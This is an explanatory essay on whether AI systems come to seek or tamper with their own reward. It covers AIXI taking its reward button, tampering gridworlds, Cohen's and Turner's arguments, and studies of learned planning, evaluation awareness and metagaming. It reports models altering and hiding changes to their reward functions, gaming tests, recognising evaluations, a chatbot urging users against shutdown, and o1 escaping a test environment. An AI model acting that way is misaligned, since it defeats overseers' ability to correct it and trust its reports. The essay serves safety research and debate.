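Williams and colleagues looked for signs of deliberate manipulation by having one trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. The model came from a therapy experiment in which 10 percent of users were receptive. It almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive the user for that purpose. The researchers are cautious about reading this as intent, because a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Training had never rewarded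 the written reasoning, yet the model came to use it to defend whatever advice the ratings had rewarded.

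## Reward as something the system can model and influence

A chatbot can learn to please its users without knowing that the thumbs-up button exists, because training strengthens the habits that earn good ratings. A more capable system might model the whole reward channel and consider plans that change the recorded ratings. How highly it would rank these plans depends on what it is maximising, and writers on AI use "reward" for at least three different things.

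### A score, a goal and a signal

Reward can mean the score a program uses to rank its options, a goal about the world (such as drivers arriving early), or a signal that arrives through a physical channel (such as the ratings that drivers enter).

Suppose a ratings database has a bug that gives five stars to any trip with an asterisk in its route name. Three route planners have world models that include the bug. The first ranks routes by total travel time on a stored map, the second by the driver's predicted arrival time, and the third by the rating it predicts the database will record. An asterisk changes neither the travel times nor the arrival time, so only the third planner adds asterisks to its route names.

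None of these planners favors plans that tamper with its own score. Someone could set `best_score` in Karnofsky's loop to a million, but the loop compares futures by predicted outcomes, such as minutes on the road, not by the value of that variable.

A system with a goal about the world may have an indirect reason to interfere with its reward channel. Suppose engineers use ratings to retrain a route planner. The planner might predict that low ratings will make it prefer scenic roads after retraining, which would make drivers late. If its score counts the journeys of future drivers, interfering to keep the ratings high could raise that score. This is an example of instrumental convergence, and the planner would value the ratings only as a means to a higher score.

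### AIXI and its reward button

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, receives an observation and a reward at every step. It ranks policies by the reward it expects to receive in total:

```
value(policy) = sum over programs q of
                2^(-length of q) × total future reward
                                   that q predicts under the policy
```

AIXI's formula sums over every program that reproduces all of AIXI's observations and rewards so far, and it gives shorter programs more weight. It has no term for the work that people meant to reward.

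Suppose AIXI's operators press a reward button once for each hour of work they like, and 1,000 hours remain. If AIXI keeps working, it will get 800 rewards. It could instead spend 50 hours, without reward, trying to take the button. It has a 0.9 probability of succeeding and collecting a reward in each of the remaining 950 hours, and if it fails it gets nothing. The attempt has an expected reward of 0.9 × 950 = 855, which is more than 800, so AIXI tries to take the button. If the probability of success were 0.8, the expected reward would be 760 and AIXI would keep working. An operator who sees AIXI working therefore can't tell whether it is safe or just expects an attempt to fail.

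The operators might also take the button back, so AIXI would gain by making sure they couldn't. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, review arguments that agents like AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, to control their own reward. AIXI doesn't need a self-model for this, because the button is part of its environment. Cohen and his colleagues also describe an agent that, under an assumption they tested empirically, would eventually learn that nothing it does to the outside world affects its reward. It would then have no incentive to influence that world.

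According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter discussed in his 2005 book the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI that humans reward, might manipulate or threaten them to get more reward. Hibbard admits that his own 2001 proposal has the same weakness. He had suggested rewarding an AI when people's faces, voices and body language expressed happiness, but the AI could alter people so that they expressed more happiness. He illustrates this with an AI that first works for a person and later operates on the person's brain, so that the reward no longer depends on the work.

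### Could people run AIXI as a tool?

Karnofsky's 2012 proposal to print AIXI's best policy for people to examine had another problem besides readability. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky pointed out that AIXI's formula is about sense data, including reward. Programmers can replace the reward with anything else they can compute from the program's inputs, but the formula gives them no way to refer to the world outside.

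For example, a hospital might ask AIXI for a policy that makes the waiting-room camera show empty chairs. Holding a photograph of empty chairs in front of the lens would satisfy the request. A version that only prints its policy has no incentive to hide the photograph, so if the printout was clear, the managers could reject the plan. They might then add a second camera and ask again. But the program would still search for policies that produce certain pictures, and a more complicated trick might be harder to recognise in the printout.

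Yudkowsky suggested a smaller problem that nobody had solved, set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid. The task was to specify a system with unlimited computing power that would behave as if its goal were to make gliders. The designers couldn't decide in advance how the system's world model would represent the grid, and the system had to make real gliders, not just the sense data that usually accompany them.

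Karnofsky replied that he had chosen AIXI because it was unusually precise, not because he thought it promising. He noted that ordinary software also works from limited inputs and still predicts things about the outside world, as Google Maps does when it estimates a journey. Yudkowsky agreed that other systems needn't share AIXI's problems. He concluded more generally that people should look much harder at an equation before they believe it does what they want.

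Karnofsky's example works because the programmers of Google Maps decided in advance which data represent roads and journeys, so they can write a score that counts minutes on the road. AIXI's programs may represent the world in any way, so its designers can't identify the part that represents a patient or a chair. A tool with a goal about the world therefore needs a world model that its designers understand well enough to locate what they care about.

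### Two kinds of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides the reward process into a reward function, which is usually a computer program, equipment that gives the function information about the world, and sometimes a way for users to update the function. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes the program or the feedback that trains it, and it tampers with the function's input if it makes the information misleading.

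A robot that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might tamper with its reward function by writing its own update that always gives it the maximum reward. A self-driving car that found a bug in its GPS receiver might tamper with the reward function's input by making itself appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving. Everitt and colleagues distinguish both from finding a loophole in a badly designed task. If a cleaning robot gets points for each item it picks up, it can earn more by dropping the same item and picking it up again, without interfering with the reward process.

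They illustrate tampering with a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. The reward at each step is

```
reward = d × (diamonds in goal area) + r × (rocks in goal area)
```

where d and r are each either 1 or -1. At first they have the wrong values, so the agent gets a point for each rock and loses one for each diamond. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects both values. But the agent can also step on other squares that switch the values.

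A standard agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both d and r to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3 points per step, but by the user's standard it should get 1 - 2 = -1.

In another version of the grid, the reward depends on what the agent's camera shows, and the agent can add fake diamonds to the picture. It gets the most reward by filling the camera's view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. An agent that also navigates with this camera has some reason not to block its view, but that reason disappears if the reward function uses a separate camera.

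### Judging the future by the current reward function

One of the solutions that Everitt and colleagues examine goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 2007. An agent can evaluate every predicted future with the reward function it has now. If S2 and S3 are the states of the world at the next two steps, and F1, F2 and F3 are the reward functions in force from now on, the two approaches differ as follows:

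```
standard agent:            R(S2, F2) + R(S3, F3) + ...
current-function agent:    R(S2, F1) + R(S3, F1) + ...
```

The standard agent can get a higher total by changing F2 or F3. The current-function agent scores future states with F1, which is already fixed when the agent chooses, so replacing F1 later doesn't raise the score of the same states.

The agent may still care about later changes to the function, because they affect what it will do. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish agents that plan for such changes from agents that plan as if they would keep their current function. They also consider an agent that treats the user's corrections as evidence about the function the user really intends. Their predictions for the grid are:

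| Agent | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both values to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignores changes to it | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Learns what the user intends | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user is protecting a mistaken reward function, because a corrected one would make it stop collecting rocks. It has not tampered to get a higher reward under some new function. The agent that ignores future changes has no reason to resist correction. The agent that learns from the user wants the correction, but it might be so eager for information that it would forcefully interrogate the user, a danger Everitt and colleagues mention.

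Everitt, Kumar and Hutter argue in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that a precise principle saves people from guessing which agents are safe. But the principle's guarantee depends on several assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it was willing to cooperate. The function must also evaluate the state of the world rather than later versions of itself.

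Current-function planning doesn't prevent an agent from putting false images in front of its own camera. Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world instead of what it observes. An agent that had taped fake diamonds to its lens would still believe there were no diamonds in the goal area, so it would gain nothing. But the reward function would have to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, a problem similar to finding the gliders in AIXI's programs. Designers would also still have to choose a good reward function, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

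Karnofsky's loop already has much of this protection, because `build_score` fixes the rule for ranking outcomes before the search begins. A plan wouldn't score any higher by rewriting the rule afterwards. The loop also scores predicted outcomes rather than expected camera readings. But if the user asks for the highest possible ratings in the database, editing the database would fulfill the request. Everitt's solutions don't change what the user asked for, so the loop might rank that plan first.

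### The signal and what it stands for

When a designer can't write the goal down, people may instead teach it to the system by sending rewards, and the system has to work out what the rewards are for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that it can never do this from the rewards alone. A large reward may mean that something about the world satisfied the people who sent it, but the system may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can rule this out.

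For example, a warehouse robot receives a point for each hour in which its camera shows a green light. The manager switches the light on when the warehouse is tidy. The robot's experience fits both the hypothesis that it gets points for tidiness and the hypothesis that it gets points whenever the camera shows green. The robot can test these hypotheses by holding a green card in front of the camera while the warehouse is a mess. If it still gets a point, the points don't depend on tidiness.

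Suppose the robot gives the green-picture hypothesis a probability of only 0.1. Tidying earns an average of 0.8 points per hour, and 1,000 hours remain. If the hypothesis is true, the card earns 1 point per hour, or 200 extra points in total. If it is false, the robot loses 0.8 points by spending an hour with the card before going back to tidying. The expected gain from trying the card is 0.1 × 200 = 20 points, and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 points, so the robot should try it. With only ten hours left, the expected gain would be smaller than the expected loss.

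The robot's reward depends on the picture, even if the manager says the light was only meant to stand for tidiness, so the experiment gives the robot an accurate prediction. It can then get more reward by protecting the camera and the card from anyone who might remove them. A very capable system might keep taking resources to make its reward slightly more secure, and so come into conflict with people.

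Cohen and his co-authors need six assumptions to get that far. A route planner with a fixed score and fixed data doesn't meet all of them:

| Assumption, in simplified form | Route planner with a fixed score |
|---|---|
| The system forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as people do | May hold for a very capable planner |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts accordingly | Fails, because it doesn't choose what to learn |
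| It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that the signal is the goal | Doesn't apply, because programmers wrote the score |
| Experiments that distinguish the hypotheses are cheap | Fails, because it runs no experiments |
| If no theoretical argument rules something out, a system with enough possible actions can probably do it | Doubtful, because the planner can only print |
| A sufficiently advanced system can win a contest against a weaker one, if winning is possible | Doesn't apply unless its score creates a contest |

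The most important difference is that the argument concerns a system that learns its goal and plans in an unknown environment, whereas the planner is given its goal as a rule. The planner could model exactly how drivers' ratings reach the database and still have no uncertainty about what it should maximise.

The argument can still apply to a system that only prints text, if the system keeps learning from the response. The route planner that maximises ratings could display 27 minutes to one driver and 33 to another, and compare the ratings. Each display is then an experiment that is easy to run. If the planner chooses displays partly to find out what produces ratings, it satisfies the assumptions about learning and experiments even though it only shows text.

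Cohen also accepts that some agents will not meet the assumptions. A system that has seen only chess positions might never seriously consider that a computer somewhere stores the result in a memory cell, because "I get a reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis. He expects systems that do useful work in the real world to be less biased toward the simpler hypothesis, since they already need to know about computers and people.

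### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, whose theorem about power-seeking appeared earlier, argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, the thing that trained agents optimise. His argument concerned policy gradient methods, a family of training methods that make actions more likely when they lead to reward. In its simplest form, the training step is

```
new weights = old weights
            + step size × reward × (direction that makes the action more likely)
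```

In AIXI's formula, the agent tries to predict and maximise reward. Here, the training program uses reward as a multiplier when it adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the neural network, after the network has acted. The network may never represent the reward.

Turner imagined people pressing a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later learns how the button works. It might predict that pressing the button would train it to keep doing so, and that it would then stop clearing up rubbish. If it had come to care about clearing up rubbish, it would have a reason not to press the button.

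He also rejected the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected animals for reproductive success, but animals don't aim only at that. If a robot gets a reward every time it reaches a red door, training selects equally for reaching the door and for reaching red things. We can't infer from the reward alone which one the robot will pursue.

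Cohen replied that a system can't do well in many unfamiliar situations without trying to find out what earns reward. His example was an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. It has to use its first attempts at each game to test ideas about what counts as success, and then do what succeeds. If reward measures success, this amounts to deliberately pursuing reward. A critic suggested that the agent might do so only because it liked games or was competitive. Cohen answered that the agent's deeper motive doesn't matter, because his argument is about what it does.

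The reply explains why a capable agent might learn to investigate how it earns points, but it doesn't establish that the agent would rather take control of the points than win the game. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. An agent could use the score on the screen as evidence of how to win and still reject a cheat that displayed a high score without a win. Its earlier training would have to teach it to prefer winning, and Cohen's argument doesn't settle whether it would.

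Others objected that Turner had considered too few training methods. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that Gwern thinks reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that could settle how broad that range is. Critics also pointed to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself and searches ahead before it moves. Turner had conceded that AIXI would maximise reward, and he suspected that the share of a system's computation devoted to search at run time matters a lot.

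AlphaZero shows why it helps to distinguish the meanings of reward. Its search looks for moves that lead to a win, so it optimises a score. But its world model contains only the game, so it can't plan to change the computer that records the result. Gwern can be right that many algorithms optimise something called reward, even if few of the resulting systems would interfere with a reward channel.

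Turner later revised part of his argument. In 2022 he had assumed that a system would usually know little about reward when training by reward began. Language models already know a lot about it, because they have read about reinforcement learning and about AI systems that seek reward. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

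### Reward hacking in trained agents

Researchers use "reward hacking" for both tampering with a reward and exploiting a flawed test. A coding model that writes the expected answers into its program, instead of solving the problem, exploits the test without tampering with the reward process. Turner thinks nearly all the reward hacking observed so far exploits flawed tests in this way.

The studies described here are evidence about what an agent does when it has information about its scorer. They don't show a tool turning into an agent, because the systems were already agents when researchers observed the behaviour.

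Anthropic compares reward tampering to hacking an employer's payroll system and adding a zero to one's salary. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at the company tried to lead a version of its model Claude, step by step, from milder forms of gaming its reward to changing its own reward function. The model changed the function in far less than 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. When it did, it didn't always tell the user, and it sometimes tried to hide the change.

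Turner takes the low rate as support for his view, since the model rarely tampered even though the researchers had encouraged gaming. But the trials also show that such training can occasionally produce tampering, and even a very low rate could matter for an agent that makes millions of decisions.

In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, a model that learned to hack the reward in its training tasks also became misaligned in other ways. This suggests that a flawed scorer may affect a model's behaviour beyond the tasks it scores.

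Cheating also makes agents' abilities harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Two months later, METR reported on agents that seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked.

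## Whether trained models search over the effects of their own outputs

Karnofsky's loop compares actions because a programmer wrote it to do so. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, and nobody specifies how it should choose an output. The first premise, that the system searches over possible outputs and picks one by a score, may therefore be true of some trained models and false of others. For example, the chatbots that learned to encourage gullible users may have learned only a habit of responding that way, with all the comparison of outputs done by the training program.

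### What training on fixed data rewards

Most networks learn by gradient descent. For each example, the training program measures the network's error, works out how a small change to each weight would alter that error, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. If the examples are a fixed collection, such as text gathered last year, the network's predictions can't affect the right answers, so it can't lower its error by changing the world.

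An earlier example shows what this kind of training leaves out. Announcing p made the real probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and only 0.6 was self-consistent. The expected Brier loss changes with p at one of two rates, depending on whether the calculation includes people's reaction:

```
outcome held fixed:    2 × (p - f(p))

reaction included:     2 × (p - f(p)) × (1 - f'(p))
                       + f'(p) × (1 - 2 × f(p))
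```

Here f'(p), the strength of the forecast's influence, is 0.5. At p = 0.6, the rate with the outcome held fixed is 0, so ordinary training leaves the forecast unchanged. With the reaction included, the rate is -0.1, so announcing slightly more than 0.6 would reduce the loss. A program that followed this rate would keep raising its forecast until it reached 1. Ordinary training doesn't raise the forecast because the data don't show what would have happened after a different one.

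### How training can select for influence anyway

Hudson asks how a predictor could learn to influence outcomes if no training step takes that influence into account. One answer is that the predictor might search when it runs, comparing possible predictions by the score each would get. Another is that the predictor might be selected by something besides gradient descent, such as an outer training procedure that keeps the most successful of several models, or competition between companies.

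A predictor might also generalise in an unexpected way. On old bank records, the rules "report the true probability" and "report whatever will have the lowest loss" produce the same forecasts, so training can't distinguish between them, but the forecasts differ once depositors start reading them. Hudson adds that developers might one day build powerful models without gradient updates, in which case the argument about fixed data wouldn't apply.

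Many systems also learn from data they helped produce. A news site may retrain its recommender every night on the day's clicks, which depend on what the recommender showed. Each update still treats the clicks as fixed, but the recommender can become more accurate either by predicting its readers better or by ending up with readers who are easier to predict.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learning programs take the second way. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve a program's performance, and hidden if the program learns as though the incentive weren't there. They built two very small tests in which influence improves performance.

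In the forecasting test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so on any single turn the best forecast is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next turn. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Forecasting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per turn. Always forecasting zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second lowers this to about 1.25, because the error on the second rises by about 0.25 while the error on the first falls from 1 to zero.

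The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current round's reward and takes a full point off the next round's. A program that always defects gets -0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the program to learn only from the current round's reward, so it should defect.

Programs trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which several copies of the program learn side by side. At regular intervals, the loop replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to all the copies' settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the high forecast or to cooperate, although the loss and the rewards had not changed. A copy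 that had recently given up some performance was already benefiting from it when the outer loop compared it with the others.

This explanation doesn't cover every case, because the programs sometimes cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every round. Krueger and colleagues suspect this happened because a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperators tend to have good scores. They found the same problem without an outer loop in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

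Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from its investment. In the small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every round, where cooperation still reached 20 percent.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Users became more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top of the page, and those who liked what they saw visited more often. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests changed faster and further, and its audience narrowed faster. At equal accuracy, the outer loop caused extra change only above 60 percent accuracy. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation. The simulation provides little evidence about how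 much real news sites change their readers, since Krueger and colleagues built the changes into it, but it shows that the choice of training method can make such changes larger.

The program in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, its probability of defecting, so it had no room for a self-model or a search. The outer loop did the searching, and it scored each copy partly by the effects of that copy's earlier moves. The first premise can therefore be true of a training process without being true of the program it produces. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues found an agent when they considered the thermostat together with its designers. A company that trains twenty predictors on fixed data and keeps the one its users rate highest is running a simple outer loop by hand.

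### When a network learns to search

A network could also do the searching itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are not optimisers either. The paper calls a trained network that does search a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

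They offer a simple model of when this is likely. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Training can supply P bits in total, and it faces N kinds of situation that each need a different response. It can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it runs. The optimisation available in each situation is then

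```
(P - f(x)) / N + x
```

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x squared. With 2 kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 1, and nearly all of the 500.5 bits come from habits prepared in training. With 60 kinds, the best choice is x = 30, and the network's own search supplies 30 of the 31.7 bits. So varied tasks favour learned search, at least if the search doesn't get harder to build as the variety grows, as Hubinger and colleagues assume.

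A preference for compact networks also encourages search, because a general method for finding paths takes less space to store than a list of every turn in a long maze. A penalty on running time instead favours ready-made rules. Tasks that involve people may encourage search too, because people plan, and a network that can predict their plans already has much of what it needs to make its own.

In 2019 these were only arguments, but researchers have since found networks that learned to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, from rewards alone, without being programmed to plan. The network stores future moves in certain groups of internal values. It builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and shortens a path that runs into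 a wall so that another can replace it. When the researchers erased the stored values in the 59 groups that hold paths, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 groups reduced it by 10.5 percent. Conflicting paths suppress each other until only the strongest remains, which is a kind of comparison, though less explicit than `score` in Karnofsky's loop.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that Leela, a chess network, represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one. The researchers followed one line of play at a time and didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, so Leela may look ahead without searching.

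Researchers have traced only very short-range planning in language models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models the opening "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models, represented "accountant" before it chose the article, and switching that representation off made the model worse at choosing "an". Smaller versions had weaker forms of the same mechanism. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

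All three networks choose outputs partly for what comes later, which is a box on a target, a chess move or the next word. None of these results involves a reader's reaction or the computer the network runs on. They also provide little evidence about the largest systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial remaining gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, and explaining planning or deception in a frontier model.

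### What language models know about themselves

Language models come much closer to meeting the second premise, about what the world model contains. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, covers seven components of a model's knowledge of itself and its situation. In one test, the model must judge whether a short piece of text comes from an evaluation or from real use.

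Other researchers have tested whether models know things about themselves that they couldn't have read. Felix Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that a model could predict its own answers to simple questions better than a second model trained on records of those answers could. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to choose risky options described itself as a risk-taker, although no training example described that tendency. Later that year, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best of them detected and named the concept, but only about 20 percent of the time.

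Models are better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

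Part of models' ability to tell tests from real use may come from recognising a writing style. Differences in which model produced a conversation explained about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and every judge found Claude's conversations the most like real use. Because Li and colleagues asked their question directly, they measured whether a model can tell a test from real use, not whether it makes this distinction unprompted during ordinary work or acts on it. But in other experiments that they review, models' behaviour on safety-relevant tasks changed when researchers strengthened or removed the internal signals for test awareness.

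### Reasoning about graders

Models' written reasoning gives some evidence of whether they think about tests without being prompted to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over an experimental training run. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent over training. The two companies used different tests, so their percentages aren't comparable.

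A model may also write about tests more often without getting better at recognising them. Models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed up the finding. It uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen when the task itself doesn't mention this. According to OpenAI, such reasoning increased in o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning aimed only at capability. The increase appeared in tests of ability, games and tests of alignment. In a related experiment, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model came to favour hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions as this kind of training went on.

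That result bears directly on the third premise, since the model gave more weight to its score when the score and the instructions disagreed. The transcripts of metagaming are harder to interpret. A critical essay, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, singles out a transcript in which o3 was answering a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The dataset's questions are about the model's own situation, so some reasoning about tests is unsurprising. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves regard metagaming as broadly useful reasoning that does no harm on its own.

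A better test would change what a model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) takes this kind of approach, which resembles the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents. If a model's answers change to match its beliefs about what earns reward, it is choosing them at least partly to earn it.

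### Knowledge without a goal

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose outputs for their effects. If a coding agent edits a file at step 3 and the tests pass at step 40, the update makes that edit more likely. Training on fixed text doesn't update the model based on the effects of its outputs. Yet a model trained only to predict text can describe language models, the companies that make them and how they are trained, because its training text covers all of these. It therefore has much of the knowledge described in the second premise, even though it hasn't learned to choose words for their effect on readers.

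Commenters under the LessWrong version of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) discussed a story that AI safety researchers had often told, in which someone orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron. The broom maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, so it floods the room and resists anyone who tries to stop it. One commenter expected that a robot controlled by a language model would just fill the cauldron and stop when asked. Another attributed such good sense to imitation, which teaches a model what people mean by an instruction. A model that does what a person would do in its place isn't maximising anything about the cauldron.

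But imitation also means that the model's behaviour depends on whom it imitates. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as predicting what a set of "cameras" would show, by which they mean the processes that collect text from the internet. They assume that the model makes each prediction as accurate as possible and never chooses a prediction to make later ones easier. Such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so.

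Suppose someone prompts a predictor with the title page of a brilliant research report from 2040. The most likely author may be an AI, in which case the predictor will write what that AI would write. If that AI would have put something harmful in the report, an accurate prediction will include it. The user can't rule this out by naming a human author, because the prompt supplies only text, and an AI could still have written a report with a person's name on it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues nevertheless consider careful use of predictors the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work out of AI, mainly because prediction is a simple objective to train.

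The route planner that maximises ratings shows how this affects the first premise. If a text predictor continues that planner's log, it will write "33 minutes" for a trip that takes 27, because the planner would have displayed 33. The predictor was not trained to maximise drivers' ratings. It has either picked up the planner's habits from earlier entries or reproduced the planner's search to predict the result. A driver who reads the log gets the same misleading time in both cases.

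### The forecasts of 2012, judged in 2023 and 2026

In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, West (2023) asked in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* whether Karnofsky or his critics had been right. JP Addison thought both had been fairly wrong, because single systems had become more general than the tool camp expected but were "extremely non-agentic", and testers had to coax GPT-4 into showing even basic agency. Oliver Habryka disagreed because the models were predicting humans, who are quite agentic. He mentioned Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had tried to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down.

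Another participant, RobertM, thought the distinction was basically irrelevant to safety. In his view, a system that makes better plans than people must be aiming at something, whether or not anyone lets it act. The predictors of 2023 are a partial counterexample, because they could write plans by imitating planners. Their plans were not better than people's, however.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought that companies were by default building the kind of agents Karnofsky's critics had feared. He said he would count himself very wrong if, in five years, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people, even though nobody had coordinated to stop companies from building such agents.

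Three and a half years later, he has been right about long series of actions. METR had estimated that GPT-4 could complete tasks about 3.5 minutes long with a 50 percent success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a length of at least 16 hours, at the same success rate, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Agents are also now common enough that Li and colleagues could draw on public records of real coding sessions, including some in which agents deleted data or took unauthorised actions.

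Part of this agency came from the software around the models. In 2023, hobbyists were already running models in loops like Tallinn's master program, but GPT-4 didn't complete 16-hour tasks in them. Since then, nobody has cleanly separated the contributions of better pretraining, reinforcement learning on long tasks and better surrounding software. The increase in reasoning about graders is easier to attribute, because researchers observed it within single training runs.

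Yudkowsky's side of the debate sees the trend as support for its view. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. The page also says that companies are trying to make their AIs agentic because users and investors want it.

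Karnofsky was wrong about which kind of system companies would develop by default, though he was right that a very general system could consist mainly of prediction. Gwern's forecast that people would want agents has been the most accurate. But the companies set out to build agents and trained their models to act, so their success is poor evidence that a tool would have become an agent on its own.

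## Staying a tool by leaving things out of the world model

The second premise is that the system's world model represents the system itself, its overseers, the resources it can reach and its reward channel. A planner can't search through things it doesn't represent, so designers might keep the system a tool by leaving some of these out of the model. They could confine the model to one narrow subject, remove the system's concept of itself, or stop it from modelling minds.

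### Narrow domains

Chess engines such as AlphaZero can't plan to affect anything outside the game, because their world models contain only the game. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. A drug company may spend millions because of that prediction, but AlphaFold can't take that spending into account when it predicts a shape, because it doesn't represent the company.

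A more ambitious example is the "Math Oracle", a theorem-proving machine proposed in the 2012 comments under *Tools versus agents*. It would know some axioms, the statement to prove, the description of an idealised computer, and its own source code. It could design and run any program on that computer, but people would restore it to its initial state after each problem so that it couldn't accumulate knowledge. The commenter argued that even AIXI couldn't work out what the real world was like from so little, because many different worlds could contain the same axioms and code. The Math Oracle would therefore model itself only as a mathematical object, and wouldn't know about the building it was in or the people who could switch it off.

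Another commenter replied that abstract mathematics alone wouldn't change the world. With some physics, the system could solve engineering problems, and with enough knowledge of the earth and its people, it could become very dangerous. The proposer thought mathematics was useful enough by itself, but that the main benefit was being able to study safely how a superintelligence behaves.

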